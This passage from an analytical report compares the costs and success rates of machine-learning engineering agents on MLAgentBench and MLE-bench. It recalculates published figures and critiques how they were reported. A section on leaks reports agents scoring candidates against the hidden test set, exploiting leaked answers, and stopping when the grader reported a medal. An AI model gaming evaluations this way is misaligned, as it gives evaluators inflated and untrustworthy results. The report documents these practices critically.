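Gandhi and colleagues found that Gemini alone succeeded in 10.2% of runs and cost $0.044 per run at its paid rate, while GPT-4 alone cost $0.931 per run. It is therefore cheaper to try Gemini first and use GPT-4 only when Gemini fails. Even if a checker could perfectly tell success from failure, the expected cost would be 0.044 + 0.898 × 0.931, or about $0.88. This is only about 5% less than using GPT-4 alone, because about nine in ten attempts would still need a full GPT-4 run.

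*Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026) raises the same objection to cascades in general and has the large model supply hints instead of complete answers. BudgetMLAgent's expert calls are similar in that GPT-4 suggests what to do at one step and Gemini continues from there.

### Eleven tasks and the headline result

Gandhi and colleagues used 11 MLAgentBench tasks. They left out two tasks whose datasets were too large for their computers and the two on writing research tools. Each run could take up to 30 actions and counted as a success if it met the benchmark's 10% rule. Every success rate they report for their own agents is a multiple of 12.5%, which implies eight runs per task.

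The success rates that BudgetMLAgent reports for GPT-4 and Claude as single agents come from the 2023 MLAgentBench paper, not from new runs. The GPT-4 agents in that paper had the same number of runs and the same limit on actions as BudgetMLAgent.

Gandhi and colleagues first put free models into the single-agent scaffold. CodeLlama and Mixtral, which have openly available weights, never succeeded. Mixtral almost never produced the required format, and CodeLlama planned too poorly to finish a task. Gemini did best, with a success rate of 10.2%. Next they gave Gemini the planner and worker profiles and placed GPT-3.5 above it in the cascade. The success rate rose to 22.7%, equal to GPT-4's average. GPT-3.5 also often failed to produce the required format, so they replaced it with GPT-4 and added the expert calls.

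That final version succeeded in 32.95% of runs at an average cost of $0.054, compared with 22.72% at $0.931 for GPT-4 alone. This is a 94.2% reduction in cost, according to the abstract. Gemini counts as free, so the $0.054 is all spent on GPT-4.

### Putting a price on Gemini

The table shows how the results change when Gemini has a price. All the agents in it ran without retrieval. The cost per success is the average cost per run divided by the success rate.

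| Agent | Success rate | Cost per run, Gemini free | Cost per run, Gemini paid | Cost per success, Gemini free | Cost per success, Gemini paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 22.7% | $0.931 | $0.931 | $4.10 | $4.10 |
| Claude alone | 20.0% | $0.092 | $0.092 | $0.46 | $0.46 |
| Gemini alone | 10.2% | $0 | $0.044 | $0 | $0.43 |
| Gemini, with GPT-3.5 in the cascade | 22.7% | $0.0001 | $0.032 | $0.0004 | $0.14 |
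| BudgetMLAgent (Gemini, with GPT-4) | 33.0% | $0.054 | $0.120 | $0.16 | $0.36 |

At its paid rate, Gemini adds $0.066 to an average BudgetMLAgent run, more than the run's GPT-4 calls cost, and brings the total to $0.120. Using GPT-4 alone then costs about 8 times as much as BudgetMLAgent, down from 17 times. The change looks smaller as a percentage saving, which falls from 94.2% to 87.1%, because both percentages are close to 100. Gandhi and colleagues give both savings in their introduction but only the larger one in the abstract.

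A BudgetMLAgent run costs 41% less than a Claude run if Gemini is free, but 30% more if Gemini is paid. Gandhi and colleagues discuss only the 41% saving. In the versions with retrieval, BudgetMLAgent is cheaper than Claude in both cases, but paying for Gemini reduces the saving from 64% to 22%.

A more expensive run can still be better value. *Is Escalation Worth It?* compares each cascade with the best single model for the same budget. At BudgetMLAgent's $0.120 a run, the best single agent in the table is Claude, with a 20% success rate. BudgetMLAgent's success rate is 13 percentage points higher, and its cost per success is about a fifth lower.

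The published results contain two errors. On the image-classification task, cifar10, BudgetMLAgent's paid cost is listed as $0.034, which is less than its free cost of $0.06. The reported average of $0.120 is correct only if the paid cost is about $0.094. Claude's success rates on the individual tasks average 19.3%, not 20%. Neither error changes the comparisons much.

### Dividing zero by a success rate

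Cost per success is not a useful way to compare free agents. When Gemini is free, Gemini alone and Gemini with retrieval both cost $0 per success, although their success rates differ. A free agent that succeeded once in a million runs would tie with one that never failed. For CodeLlama and Mixtral, which were also free but never succeeded, cost per success is undefined because it is zero divided by zero.

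The zero price also puts Gemini without a second model on the Pareto frontier, since no agent can cost less. At the paid price it falls off the frontier, because the version with GPT-3.5 costs less per run and succeeds more than twice as often. Adding the second model may have lowered the cost by making the runs shorter, but Gandhi and colleagues do not give token counts to confirm this.

At paid prices, the version with GPT-3.5 has the lowest cost per success in the table, at $0.14, compared with $0.36 for BudgetMLAgent. It matched GPT-4's average success rate at about 3% of the estimated cost. The abstract leaves out this result, which is arguably more striking than the headline one.

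BudgetMLAgent still succeeds more often. Moving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in the cascade, with the expert calls, adds $0.088 to the cost of a run and 10.2 percentage points to the success rate, or $0.86 for each additional success. For a buyer with only one attempt at each task, BudgetMLAgent is the better choice if a working model is worth more than $0.86, assuming the difference in success rates is real.

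A buyer could instead run the GPT-3.5 version three times for about $0.096. If the runs are independent, its success rates on the individual tasks imply that at least one of the three would succeed about 34% of the time, averaged over the 11 tasks. One BudgetMLAgent run succeeds 33% of the time and costs $0.120. However, the buyer would need to recognise which of the three GPT-3.5 runs had worked, and would have to pay for model training in all three. None of these figures include training costs. Gandhi and colleagues did not test repeated runs of this kind.

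### How they estimated the cost of GPT-4

The $0.931 for GPT-4 is an estimate, because Huang and colleagues did not publish the exact cost of their runs. Gandhi and colleagues took the average number of tokens that Gemini and CodeLlama used as single agents, multiplied it by 0.809 and applied GPT-4's price.

Gandhi and colleagues chose 0.809 because they understood GPT-4 to have used 19.1% fewer tokens than the other agents in the 2023 study by Huang and colleagues. A copy of that study reposted online gives the figure as "119.1% less tokens", which is impossible, and Gandhi and colleagues evidently took the first digit for a mistake. The figure may instead mean that the other agents used 119.1% more tokens than GPT-4. GPT-4 would then have used about 46% as many tokens as they did, and a run would have cost about $0.53. BudgetMLAgent would still save 77% at Gemini's paid price.

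The discount applied for GPT-4 may also be too large. Huang and colleagues attributed GPT-4's lower token use to finishing early, but its lower action limit (30, compared with Claude's 50) may have contributed. Gemini and CodeLlama already had the 30-action limit, so multiplying their token counts by 0.809 could count the limit's effect twice.

The GPT-4 estimate could instead be too high, because it borrows token counts from CodeLlama, which never succeeded, and Gemini, which rarely did. In *DeployBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can install and run research software, all five models used more tokens on failed runs than on successful ones, from 28% more for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 97% more for Gemini-3.1-Pro. But GPT-4 also failed in 77% of its runs, so even if a failed run used twice as many tokens as a successful one, correcting for the different success rates would lower the estimate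 by only about 9%.

The Claude figure is even weaker. Anthropic had withdrawn Claude 1, so Gandhi and colleagues used the price of Claude Instant, a cheaper model, and both the 41% saving and the 30% excess depend on that price. The Claude cost on every task is also about a tenth of the GPT-4 cost, which suggests that both columns use the same borrowed token counts, so the comparison doesn't measure how many tokens Claude actually used.

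The large saving over GPT-4 is much more certain, and it holds whether or not Gemini is free. GPT-4 alone would have cost as little as BudgetMLAgent with paid Gemini only if it had used 13% of the estimated tokens, and none of the errors above is nearly that large. Huang and colleagues' own estimate, a few dollars per run at 2023 prices, was even higher.

### Twenty-nine successes against twenty

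The claim that BudgetMLAgent also succeeded more often is harder to establish. With eight runs on each of 11 tasks, BudgetMLAgent's 32.95% success rate is 29 successes in 88 runs, and the 22.72% it is compared with is 20. The table shows the number of successes out of eight on each task, along with BudgetMLAgent's average spending on GPT-4. The paper leaves BudgetMLAgent's CLRS result blank, but it must be zero for the published average to be correct.

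| Task | GPT-4 alone | BudgetMLAgent | BudgetMLAgent's spending on GPT-4 per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| cifar10 (classify images) | 4 | 3 | $0.060 |
| imdb (classify film reviews) | 2 | 0 | $0.071 |
| ogbn-arxiv (classify papers) | 7 | 6 | $0.026 |
| house-price (predict prices) | 1 | 6 | $0.038 |
| spaceship-titanic (classify passengers) | 1 | 8 | $0.091 |
| parkinsons-disease (predict progression) | 0 | 0 | $0.107 |
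| feedback (score essays) | 1 | 0 | $0.022 |
| llama-inference (speed up a language model) | 0 | 0 | $0.055 |
| vectorization (speed up slow code) | 0 | 6 | $0.004 |
| CLRS (imitate classic algorithms) | 4 | 0 | $0.046 |
| babylm (train a small language model) | 0 | 0 | $0.078 |
| Total or average | 20 | 29 | $0.054 |

BudgetMLAgent did better than GPT-4 on three tasks and worse on five. Neither agent succeeded on the other three. Gandhi and colleagues describe BudgetMLAgent's performance as equal or better on 45% of tasks and comparable on the rest. If the ties at zero count as equal, the first figure should be six of 11, or 55%. "Comparable" overstates its performance on CLRS, where GPT-4 succeeded in half its runs and BudgetMLAgent in none.

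The higher average depends on those three tasks. Removing any one of them would shrink BudgetMLAgent's lead from nine successes to between two and four. House-price and spaceship-titanic, both introductory Kaggle competitions with random predictions as the baseline, accounted for 14 of BudgetMLAgent's 29 successes. The version with GPT-3.5 had 13 successes on the same two tasks, five on house-price and all eight on spaceship-titanic, so GPT-4's help made little difference there.

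GPT-4 can explain little of the gain on vectorization. BudgetMLAgent spent $0.004 per run there, or about $0.03 over all eight runs. On parkinsons-disease it spent $0.107 per run on at most five calls, so the average call cost at least $0.021. If calls cost about the same on vectorization, the agent made only one or two calls in eight runs, and most of its six successes came without help from GPT-4. The version with GPT-3.5 succeeded only once in eight runs on that task, and BudgetMLAgent with retrieval never did. Gandhi and colleagues do not explain this difference in success.

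The experiment also can't show which part of the design produced the higher average. Gandhi and colleagues introduced the profiles when they added GPT-3.5 to the cascade. They then replaced GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 and, in the same step, added the expert calls, which they present as their new idea. They didn't test the GPT-4 cascade without the expert calls.

How uncertain the 10.2-point difference is depends on what a reader wants to know. The simplest calculation treats each agent's 88 runs as independent, with the same chance of success in each:

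10.2 ± 1.96 × √(0.330 × 0.670 / 88 + 0.227 × 0.773 / 88) × 100

The 95% confidence interval for BudgetMLAgent's advantage runs from about −3 to +23 percentage points, so the data are compatible with anything from a small disadvantage to a large advantage.

But the chance of success differs between tasks. If we are interested only in these 11 tasks, it is better to estimate the random variation within each task and combine the results, which gives an interval of about +1 to +20 points. This interval is somewhat too narrow, because the calculation assumes the agent could never succeed on a task it failed in all eight runs. BudgetMLAgent probably did have a higher average success rate on these tasks, but the evidence is borderline.

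The results give almost no basis for predicting which agent would succeed more often on a new task. That prediction depends on how much the difference in success rate varies between tasks. There are only 11 tasks, and the differences range from 50 points in GPT-4's favor to 87.5 points in BudgetMLAgent's. If these were a random sample of machine-learning tasks, the interval would run from about −20 to +40 points.

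The headline figure is also biased upward, because Gandhi and colleagues tried four versions with a cascade and reported the best one in the abstract. Still, BudgetMLAgent also beat GPT-4 in the comparison with retrieval, by 23 successes to 16.

The two agents also used different versions of GPT-4. BudgetMLAgent used a January 2024 version as its expert, while the results for GPT-4 alone came from an older model. By the time Gandhi and colleagues presented their work in October 2024, the final version of *MLAgentBench* had reported a higher average for Claude 3 Opus alone, though on a slightly different set of tasks.

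The MLAgentBench scaffold was a weak starting point. In *MLE-bench*, Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues tested it with GPT-4o on 75 Kaggle competitions. GPT-4o won medals in 0.8% of them with this scaffold and in 8.7% with AIDE, a scaffold built for this kind of work.

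## MLE-bench: medals and running hours, but no cost column

MLE-bench, the 75-competition test on which the MLAgentBench scaffold did so badly, has become the usual benchmark for machine-learning engineering agents since OpenAI released it in October 2024. Its public leaderboard lists each agent's medal rate and time limit, but not its token use or dollar cost.

### The competitions

Chan and colleagues began with 5,673 finished Kaggle competitions. They dropped the community competitions, which Kaggle vets less strictly, and screened the remaining 586 by hand. The 75 they kept cover images, text, audio, tables and other kinds of data.

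Kaggle often keeps the test answers secret even after a competition closes. In those cases, Chan and colleagues made a new test set from the public training data, usually by holding back 10% of it. Agents are therefore scored on different examples than the humans they are compared with. Kaggle's sample submission scored about the same on the old and new test sets, so the comparison should be fair on average. It is less certain for any one competition, such as a kidney-imaging competition whose new test set has only three samples.

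The complexity levels are based on estimates of how long an experienced engineer would need to produce a sensible solution, not counting training time. The estimate is under two hours for the 22 low-complexity competitions, two to ten hours for the 38 medium ones and more than ten hours for the 15 high ones. The low-complexity group is also called MLE-bench Lite, and researchers who can't afford to run all 75 competitions often run only that.

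The complexity labels describe human effort, whereas a medal depends on how well the human entrants did. AIDE with OpenAI's o1-preview won medals in 35.9% of the low-complexity competitions, 8.5% of the medium and 11.7% of the high. Results on Lite are also well above those on the full benchmark. Famou-Agent 2.0, for example, is listed at 80.3% on Lite and 64.4% on all 75 competitions.

### How a score becomes a medal

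The grader places the agent's score on the competition's private leaderboard, the final ranking of the human teams, and awards any medal that position would have earned under Kaggle's thresholds.

| Teams in the competition | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–99 | top 40% | top 20% | top 10% |
| 100–249 | top 40% | top 20% | top 10 teams |
| 250–999 | top 100 teams | top 50 teams | top 10 teams, plus one per 500 teams |
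| 1,000 or more | top 10% | top 5% | top 10 teams, plus one per 500 teams |

Suppose 1,485 teams entered a competition. Gold goes to the top 12, silver to 13th through 74th place, and bronze to 75th through 148th. If the team in 148th place scored 0.912, an agent scoring 0.913 would get a bronze medal and one scoring 0.911 would get no medal. In a competition with 50 teams, 20th place is enough for bronze.

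The any-medal rate is the share of attempts that earn at least bronze. It counts bronze and gold equally, which can hide large differences. *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that its own agent won medals in 76.0% of competitions when given 48 hours, while another agent, MARS+, won medals in 62.7% in 24 hours. But MARS+ won gold in 33.8% of competitions, compared with 25.3% for Pro² Agent.

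The rate also differs from the share of competitions in which an agent wins a medal at least once. For o1-preview, that share rose from 16.9% with one attempt at each competition to 34.1% with eight. *ScienceFlow* (2026) reports a much smaller gain for a newer agent. Over three runs, the agent's any-medal rate was 70.2%, or 158 medals in 225 attempts, and it won at least one medal in 54 of the 75 competitions, or 72%. It therefore won a medal in 158 of 162 attempts at those 54 competitions and in none of 63 attempts at the other 21. A buyer who paid for three runs instead of one would have gained less than two percentage points.

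### The recommended conditions and what they cost

The maintainers recommend at least three independent runs (seeds) of every competition and ask for the average with its standard error. By default, each run may last up to 24 hours on a machine with 36 virtual CPUs, 440GB of memory and one 24GB A10 GPU. Developers may use different resources if they disclose this.

One pass over the benchmark can therefore take up to 24 × 75 = 1,800 GPU-hours, and three passes up to 5,400. But Chan and colleagues found that two of their three scaffolds tended to stop early, sometimes within minutes, despite instructions to keep improving for the full 24 hours. The third, AIDE, kept prompting the model until the time ran out or it had produced 500 candidate solutions.

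MLE-bench also reports that AIDE with o1-preview used 127.5 million input tokens and 15.0 million output tokens per pass, or 1.7 million and 0.2 million per competition. The example prices used earlier, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, are not o1-preview's own. At those prices, a pass would cost about $608 without caching, or $48 per medal at the 16.9% medal rate. A similar estimate for another agent would need only its token counts, token prices and medal rate.

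The MLE-bench leaderboard does not include cost. It lists the agent, its models, its medal rates by difficulty level, its running time, the date, any known leakage of test answers, and whether the source code and grading reports are available. Chan and colleagues asked developers to disclose their hardware, internet access and any Kaggle solutions in the prompts, but not their token counts.

### From 17.1% to 78.2%

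AIDE with o1-preview was the best of the original entries, at 17.1% (slightly above the paper's figure). The best rate passed 30% in May 2025 and 50% that December. In February 2026 Disarray, which combines models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, reached 77.8%, but its developers had used feedback from the hidden test set, and the maintainers later moved it to a separate table. The best entry left on the main table by March was Famou-Agent 2.0, at 64.4%.

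*Humanize MLE Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest rate since then, 78.2% over three repeats. Its system, HMA, has two agents take turns on the same files. Each agent runs at most five experiments per turn and starts each turn with an empty context. HMA used one A10 GPU and only six hours per competition, and it chose its final submissions without seeing test scores. The HMA result appeared a month before Chen and colleagues described their own 76.0% as the highest rate reported on the full benchmark.

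The table lists some of these results with their hardware. The last column is the number of GPUs times the time limit, divided by the any-medal rate.

| Date | Agent and model | GPUs | Time limit | Any-medal rate | GPU-hours allowed per medal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2024 | AIDE, o1-preview | 1 A10 | 24 h | 17.1% | 140 |
| May 2025 | AIRA-dojo, o3 | 1 H200 | 24 h | 31.6% | 76 |
| Sep 2025 | R&D-Agent, GPT-5 | 1 V100 | 12 h | 35.1% | 34 |
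| Dec 2025 | ML-Master 2.0, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 2 RTX 4090 | 24 h | 56.4% | 85 |
| Feb 2026 | Disarray, four models (used test feedback) | 1 A100 | 24 h | 77.8% | 31 |
| Feb 2026 | MARS+, Gemini 3 Pro | 2 H100 | 24 h | 62.7% | 77 |
| Oct 2026 | HMA, two alternating agents | 1 A10 | 6 h | 78.2% | 8 |
| Nov 2026 | Pro² Agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro | 1 A100 | 24 h | 70.7% | 34 |
| Nov 2026 | Pro² Agent, same models | 1 A100 | 48 h | 76.0% | 63 |

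By this measure, HMA used about an eighteenth of the GPU time per medal that AIDE did. But HMA's agents ran at maximum reasoning effort, so reasoning tokens could make up a large part of its total cost.

More time has tended to bring diminishing returns. Pro² Agent won 53 medals with a 24-hour limit and 57 with a 48-hour limit. The 24-hour run used 1,800 GPU-hours, or 34 per medal. Doubling the limit added another 1,800 GPU-hours, or 450 for each additional medal. Chen and colleagues ran the benchmark only once at each limit, so the four additional medals could be due to luck.

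### Why equal hours do not mean equal spending

A time limit does not cap the number of model calls. An agent that develops four solutions in parallel can use roughly four times as many tokens in 24 hours as one that develops them in turn. Cost also depends on which models an agent uses. Pro² Agent uses Gemini 3.5 Flash, a lightweight model, for coding and Gemini 3.1 Pro for supervision, while Disarray uses four models, including Claude Opus 4.5. Both appear as 24-hour runs on one A100.

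GPUs on the leaderboard differ even more, ranging from a single V100, released in 2017, to a pair of H100s, which can train several times as many models in an hour. Hardware can also vary within one entry. In *Add LoongFlow MLE-Bench Results (Open Source)*, hundredwz (2026) reports that each LoongFlow run used two A10s or two H20s, depending on which machine was available.

Chan and colleagues ran AIDE with GPT-4o on a machine with no GPU, on the standard machine and on one with two GPUs. The medal rates were 9.1%, 8.7% and 10.2%, which are too close to tell apart. In the logs they examined, GPT-4o never tried to use the second GPU. On that evidence, a buyer could have rented a much cheaper machine and got the same result.

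A scaffold can also make poor use of extra running time. Li and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 16 of the competitions, and it had a medal rate of 77.1% after six hours in DeepSeek's own scaffold and 68.8% after 24 hours in ScienceFlow. With the previous version of the model, the order was reversed, with 16.7% in DeepSeek's scaffold and 25.0% in ScienceFlow. Upgrading the model made far more difference than quadrupling the time.

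Some spending happens before a run starts, so running hours don't include it. HASTE, the agent in *Why Solve It Twice?* (2026), saves skills from earlier work and reuses them. With no saved skills, it won medals in 9 of the 22 Lite competitions. After several phases of building up skills, it won medals in 17 of the 22 with a 12-hour limit. The limit doesn't cover the earlier phases, which a buyer would have to pay for at least once. Other agents come with collections of advice on which models suit which competitions, which also cost money to compile.

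Researchers can remove some of these differences by running all the agents themselves. *Praxist* (2026) does this on one pool of hardware and keeps its results apart from the public leaderboard. But each result comes from a single pass, so the variation between passes is unknown.

### Leaked answers and cheap medals

The maintainers list known faults in 11 of the 75 competitions, four of which leak their answers. In random-acts-of-pizza, where the task is to predict which online requests for a free pizza succeed, one data field reveals the outcome. Files supplied with a smartphone-positioning competition make a perfect score trivial to get, and those for the kidney-imaging competition allow a nearly perfect one. A gesture-recognition competition includes the test labels.

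An agent that finds such a leak can earn a medal without training a useful model. Suppose every run costs $10, so that a pass costs $750. If a weak agent wins 15 medals without using leaks, its cost per medal is $50. If it also wins the four leaky competitions, that cost falls to $39, a reduction of 21%. For a strong agent that goes from 53 medals to 57, the reduction is only 7%. The leaks therefore lower the cost per medal most for weak, cheap agents. The real effect may be larger, because copying an answer takes far fewer tokens than a day of experiments.

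In three more of the listed competitions, the top score is very close to the median. A standard method comes close to a medal at almost no cost, and tiny differences in score then decide who wins one. The aerial-cactus competition, in which entrants detect cacti in aerial photographs, is not on the maintainers' list but has the same problem in an extreme form. *MLE-World* (2026) reports that 150 teams share a perfect score of 1.0, and that a submission scoring 0.99996 won no medal although it ranked above 87.7% of the teams. Those figures imply about 1,220 teams, so bronze goes to roughly the top 122. All three medal thresholds are therefore exactly 1.0, and an agent that misses gold gets no medal. An agent could spend hours on the last 0.00004, which would make no practical difference to the model's users.

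Faults like these affect Lite scores more, because each Lite competition is worth 4.5 percentage points and Lite contains five of the 11 listed competitions: the pizza task, all three crowded ones and one with an incomplete sample submission.

Another problem is using the grader during a run. LoongFlow scored its candidate solutions on the hidden test set and used those scores to decide which to develop further. The user AtrixTang objected in the discussion of the submission that this meant searching against a leaked answer key, which no Kaggle entrant could do. The maintainers accepted the entry at first and later moved it to the separate table with Disarray. Critics have made a similar complaint about Famou-Agent, whose team says it used only a separate validation set. The leaderboard's leakage column depends on what developers disclose, so a blank entry does not mean there was no leakage.

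Feedback from the grader can lower an agent's cost per medal in two ways. The agent wins more medals because it can choose its best solution by the true score, and it can save money by stopping as soon as it has won. Kapso, listed at 50.7%, stopped its runs when the grader reported a medal. A company with a new dataset has no such feedback, so it would have to keep paying for experiments without knowing whether it had already reached its target.

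Models may also have learned winning solutions from public Kaggle discussions during training. Chan and colleagues tested this by rewriting the competition descriptions to make them harder to recognise, and GPT-4o's medal rate fell only from 8.5% to 8.4%. They gave no assurance that this would hold for later models.

### The second version

The maintainers have left the known faults in place because fixing them would mean new results couldn't be compared with old ones. They plan to release the corrections together as a second version in another OpenAI repository, and to archive and replace the current leaderboard. Until then, they ask developers to include the faulty competitions in their overall scores.

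The MLE-bench maintainers paused new leaderboard submissions in April 2026. The submission form now has developers declare that the agent received no signals from the hidden test set during its runs. In May, warlockee (2026) made that declaration for an agent called Orze in *Add Orze MLE-bench Lite results (90.91%, #1 on Lite)* and reported medals in 20 of 22 competitions from a single run. The 22 omit an official competition on taxi fares, in which Orze received no medal, which warlockee attributes to a fault in the grader. In its place they include the introductory spaceship-titanic competition, in which Orze won gold. On the official list, Orze would have 19 medals, or 86.4% instead of 90.9%.

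Researchers have continued to publish their results in papers, and Li and colleagues and Chen and colleagues still used the original 75 competitions in October and November 2026. The announced leaderboard changes include a column for the benchmark version, but none for tokens or cost.

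## MARS and ScienceFlow: the cost of a whole run, or the cost up to the first medal

Google's paper on MARS (February 2026) and Huawei's on ScienceFlow (August 2026) report costs that the MLE-bench leaderboard leaves out. Both give API costs in dollars for the full benchmark but exclude GPU costs. Google's team counted everything an agent spent within its time limit, while Huawei's team stopped counting at the first result good enough for a medal.

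### How MARS penalises slow training

MARS keeps its attempts in a tree and uses Monte Carlo tree search to choose which one to develop next. This method mostly returns to branches that have done well, but it also tries neglected ones. As *MARS* defines it, each working solution earns a reward:

reward = *G* × (*t* / *L*)^−0.07

*G* is the solution's validation score, rescaled so that the worst solution so far gets 0 and the best gets 1. *t* is the solution's running time, and *L* is the time limit. Halving the running time raises the reward by about 5%. If two solutions score the same but one runs in an hour and the other in four, the faster one gets about 10% more reward.

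The penalty is mild enough that a clearly better model usually outranks a faster one, even if it trains slowly. With the penalty, 19.5% of the solutions MARS explored improved on the best so far, compared with 16.1% without it. Roughly doubling the exponent made results worse because the search favored trivial models that trained quickly.

The formula counts time but not tokens. A script that trains in ten minutes earns the same reward whether the language model wrote it in one call or twenty, so MARS can use little GPU time and still run up a large API bill.

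### Four bills for the same model

Google's team compared MARS with AIDE and AIRA-dojo, two open-source agents from the leaderboard. All three used Gemini 2.5 Pro and the same type of machine, with one A100 GPU, and attempted each competition three times. The differences in their results therefore come from the scaffolds and time limits, which is rarely the case when comparing leaderboard entries. The table gives averages per competition, and its last column divides the API cost by the medal rate.

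| Agent | Model calls | Input tokens (millions) | Output tokens (millions) | API cost | Any-medal rate | Cost per medal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE, 24 hours | 294 | 3.46 | 0.63 | $10.6 | 23.1% | $46 |
| AIRA-dojo, 24 hours | 867 | 12.83 | 2.30 | $39.0 | 24.4% | $160 |
| MARS, 4 hours | 122 | 4.43 | 0.12 | $9.6 | 28.4% | $34 |
| MARS, 24 hours | 595 | 28.66 | 0.60 | $60.5 | 43.1% | $140 |

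The token counts can be used to check the published costs. Google charges $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for Gemini 2.5 Pro, for prompts of up to 200,000 tokens. Willison's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview pricing* lists the same rates from when the model first went on sale. At these rates, AIDE's 3.46 million input tokens and 0.63 million output tokens cost 3.46 × $1.25 + 0.63 × $10 = $10.63, which matches the published figure.

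| Agent | Input at $1.25 | Output at $10 | Total | Published cost | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE, 24 hours | $4.33 | $6.30 | $10.63 | $10.6 | none |
| AIRA-dojo, 24 hours | $16.04 | $23.00 | $39.04 | $39.0 | none |
| MARS, 4 hours | $5.54 | $1.20 | $6.74 | $9.6 | $2.9 |
| MARS, 24 hours | $35.83 | $6.00 | $41.83 | $60.5 | $18.7 |

The bills for AIDE and AIRA-dojo match full-price token charges to the nearest ten cents, so they include no cache discount. Output tokens account for most of both bills. MARS used the fewest output tokens per call but the most input tokens, because its prompts include lessons from earlier attempts and code split across several files. Its average call had 48,000 input tokens in the 24-hour run, compared with 12,000 for AIDE.

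MARS avoids the runaway prompt growth of a scaffold that resends its whole history. It keeps only the 30 most recent lessons, and its average prompt was just a third longer in the 24-hour run than in the 4-hour run. Total spending rose roughly in proportion to time, at $2.40 an hour in the shorter run and $2.52 an hour in the longer one.

### Where the long-prompt surcharge enters

The rest of the MARS bill comes from long prompts. Once a prompt exceeds 200,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro's input price doubles to $2.50 per million tokens and its output price rises to $15. Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* explains that the higher rates apply to the entire call, not only to the tokens above the limit. For a call with 1,000 output tokens, increasing the input from 199,000 to 201,000 tokens therefore raises the cost from about $0.26 to about $0.52.

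MARS's 24-hour run would have cost $41.83 if every call had been under the limit and $80.65 if every call had been over it. The published cost of $60.5 is about halfway between, so roughly half of the tokens were in calls over the limit. The same calculation for the 4-hour run also gives about half.

Each of those calls used more than 200,000 tokens, so at most 75 of the 595 calls in an average 24-hour run can have been over the limit. Yet they account for more than 60% of the bill, which makes them the first place to look for savings. If MARS could keep every prompt under the limit without using more tokens or losing medals, its cost per medal over 24 hours would fall from $140 to $97.

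Google's team says MARS's 24-hour run cost more than AIRA-dojo's because of the surcharge. The surcharge explains most of the $21.5 gap, but MARS would have cost $2.8 more even without it.

Caching would narrow the gap further. Google bills cached input at a tenth of the ordinary rate. If half of the input had come from the cache, the 24-hour MARS run would have cost about $37 and the AIRA-dojo run about $32, before any charge for storing the cached text. The MARS paper lists prompt caching as a future improvement, along with stopping early and giving simple coding work to cheaper models.

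Such a surcharge also makes a scaffold's cost depend on the model's price list. Google Cloud lists a doubled input price for long prompts to Gemini 3.1 Pro but a single price at any length for Gemini 3.8 Flash, so a scaffold that sends very long prompts would incur the surcharge only with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Cost per medal and cost per additional medal

The 4-hour MARS run has the lowest cost per medal in the table, at $34. It also costs less than the AIDE and AIRA-dojo runs and wins more medals than either, which leaves only the two MARS runs on the Pareto frontier. Choosing between those two requires the cost of each additional success. With *C* for the cost of a run and *R* for its success rate, this is:

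cost per additional success = (*C*₂ − *C*₁) / (*R*₂ − *R*₁)

The 24-hour run costs $50.9 more than the 4-hour run and raises the medal rate by 14.7 percentage points, so each additional medal costs about $346. This is far above the $140 average because the average includes medals that a short run would have won anyway. Without the surcharge, each additional medal would cost about $239.

A buyer who will make only one attempt should therefore choose the 24-hour run if a medal is worth more than $346, even though that run costs four times as much per medal as the 4-hour run. If a medal is worth $1,000, the 24-hour run yields an average of about $370 after API costs, and the 4-hour run yields $274. If a medal is worth $200, the 4-hour run yields more, $47 compared with $26. If a medal is worth less than $34, neither run is worth its API cost.

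The cost of each additional medal also depends on which agent the 24-hour run is compared with. The relevant comparison is with the next cheapest agent on the frontier. Google's team instead justifies the run by comparing it with AIRA-dojo, which costs $21.50 less and has a medal rate 18.7 points lower, so each additional medal costs only $115. But a buyer has no reason to start from AIRA-dojo, since the short MARS run wins more medals for a quarter of the price.

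The published cost of the 24-hour MARS run is $60.5 ± $13.8. If the second number is a standard error, a rough 95% range for the average cost is $33 to $88, or $78 to $203 per medal. AIRA-dojo's $160 per medal falls inside that range, so it's unclear which of the two is cheaper per medal. The 4-hour run's $1 advantage over AIDE is also well within the error, although that run used the GPU for at most 4 hours instead of 24.

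The large error suggests that spending varied widely. If it reflects variation across the 75 competitions, the standard deviation is about $120, twice the mean. A few competitions with very long prompts would then account for much of the total. A buyer with one dataset could therefore pay far less or far more than $60.

The costs also apply only to Gemini 2.5 Pro. With Gemini 3 Pro, the 24-hour medal rates rose to 32.4% for AIDE, 37.8% for AIRA-dojo and 56.0% for MARS, but Google's team published no costs for those runs or for the larger MARS+.

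### The short runs nobody tried

Six separate 4-hour runs of MARS would cost $57.6, slightly less than one 24-hour run, and use the same number of GPU-hours. With six GPUs, they would also finish in 4 hours. These six runs would be equivalent to Kapoor and colleagues' retry baseline, but Google's team did not report that comparison. Without it, we can't tell whether the long run's extra medals come from building on earlier lessons or from having more chances.

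If each short run had an independent 28.4% chance of a medal in every competition, at least one of the six would win a medal 87% of the time. That estimate is much too high, because agents tend to fail repeatedly on the same competitions. If all six runs won the same medals, the rate would stay at 28.4%. To match the long run's 43.1%, the six runs together would have to win medals in about 11 more competitions than a single short run does.

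Among other agents, AIDE with o1-preview doubled its medal rate with eight attempts, but ScienceFlow gained almost nothing from three. Using six runs would also require choosing one submission without seeing the hidden scores. MARS sets aside validation data with a fixed random seed, which may make scores from separate runs comparable, but the run with the best validation score will not always be the one that would have won a medal.

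The comparison also lacks a short AIDE run. If AIDE spends at an even rate, 4 hours would cost about $1.77, and any medal rate above 5.2% would give it a lower cost per medal than MARS's $34. AIDE reached 23.1% in 24 hours, so it could plausibly have passed 5.2% in the first 4. MARS's cost per medal is the lowest among the four combinations of agent and time limit that Google's team measured, but a very cheap run with a low medal rate might have a lower one.

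### ScienceFlow's costs by competition

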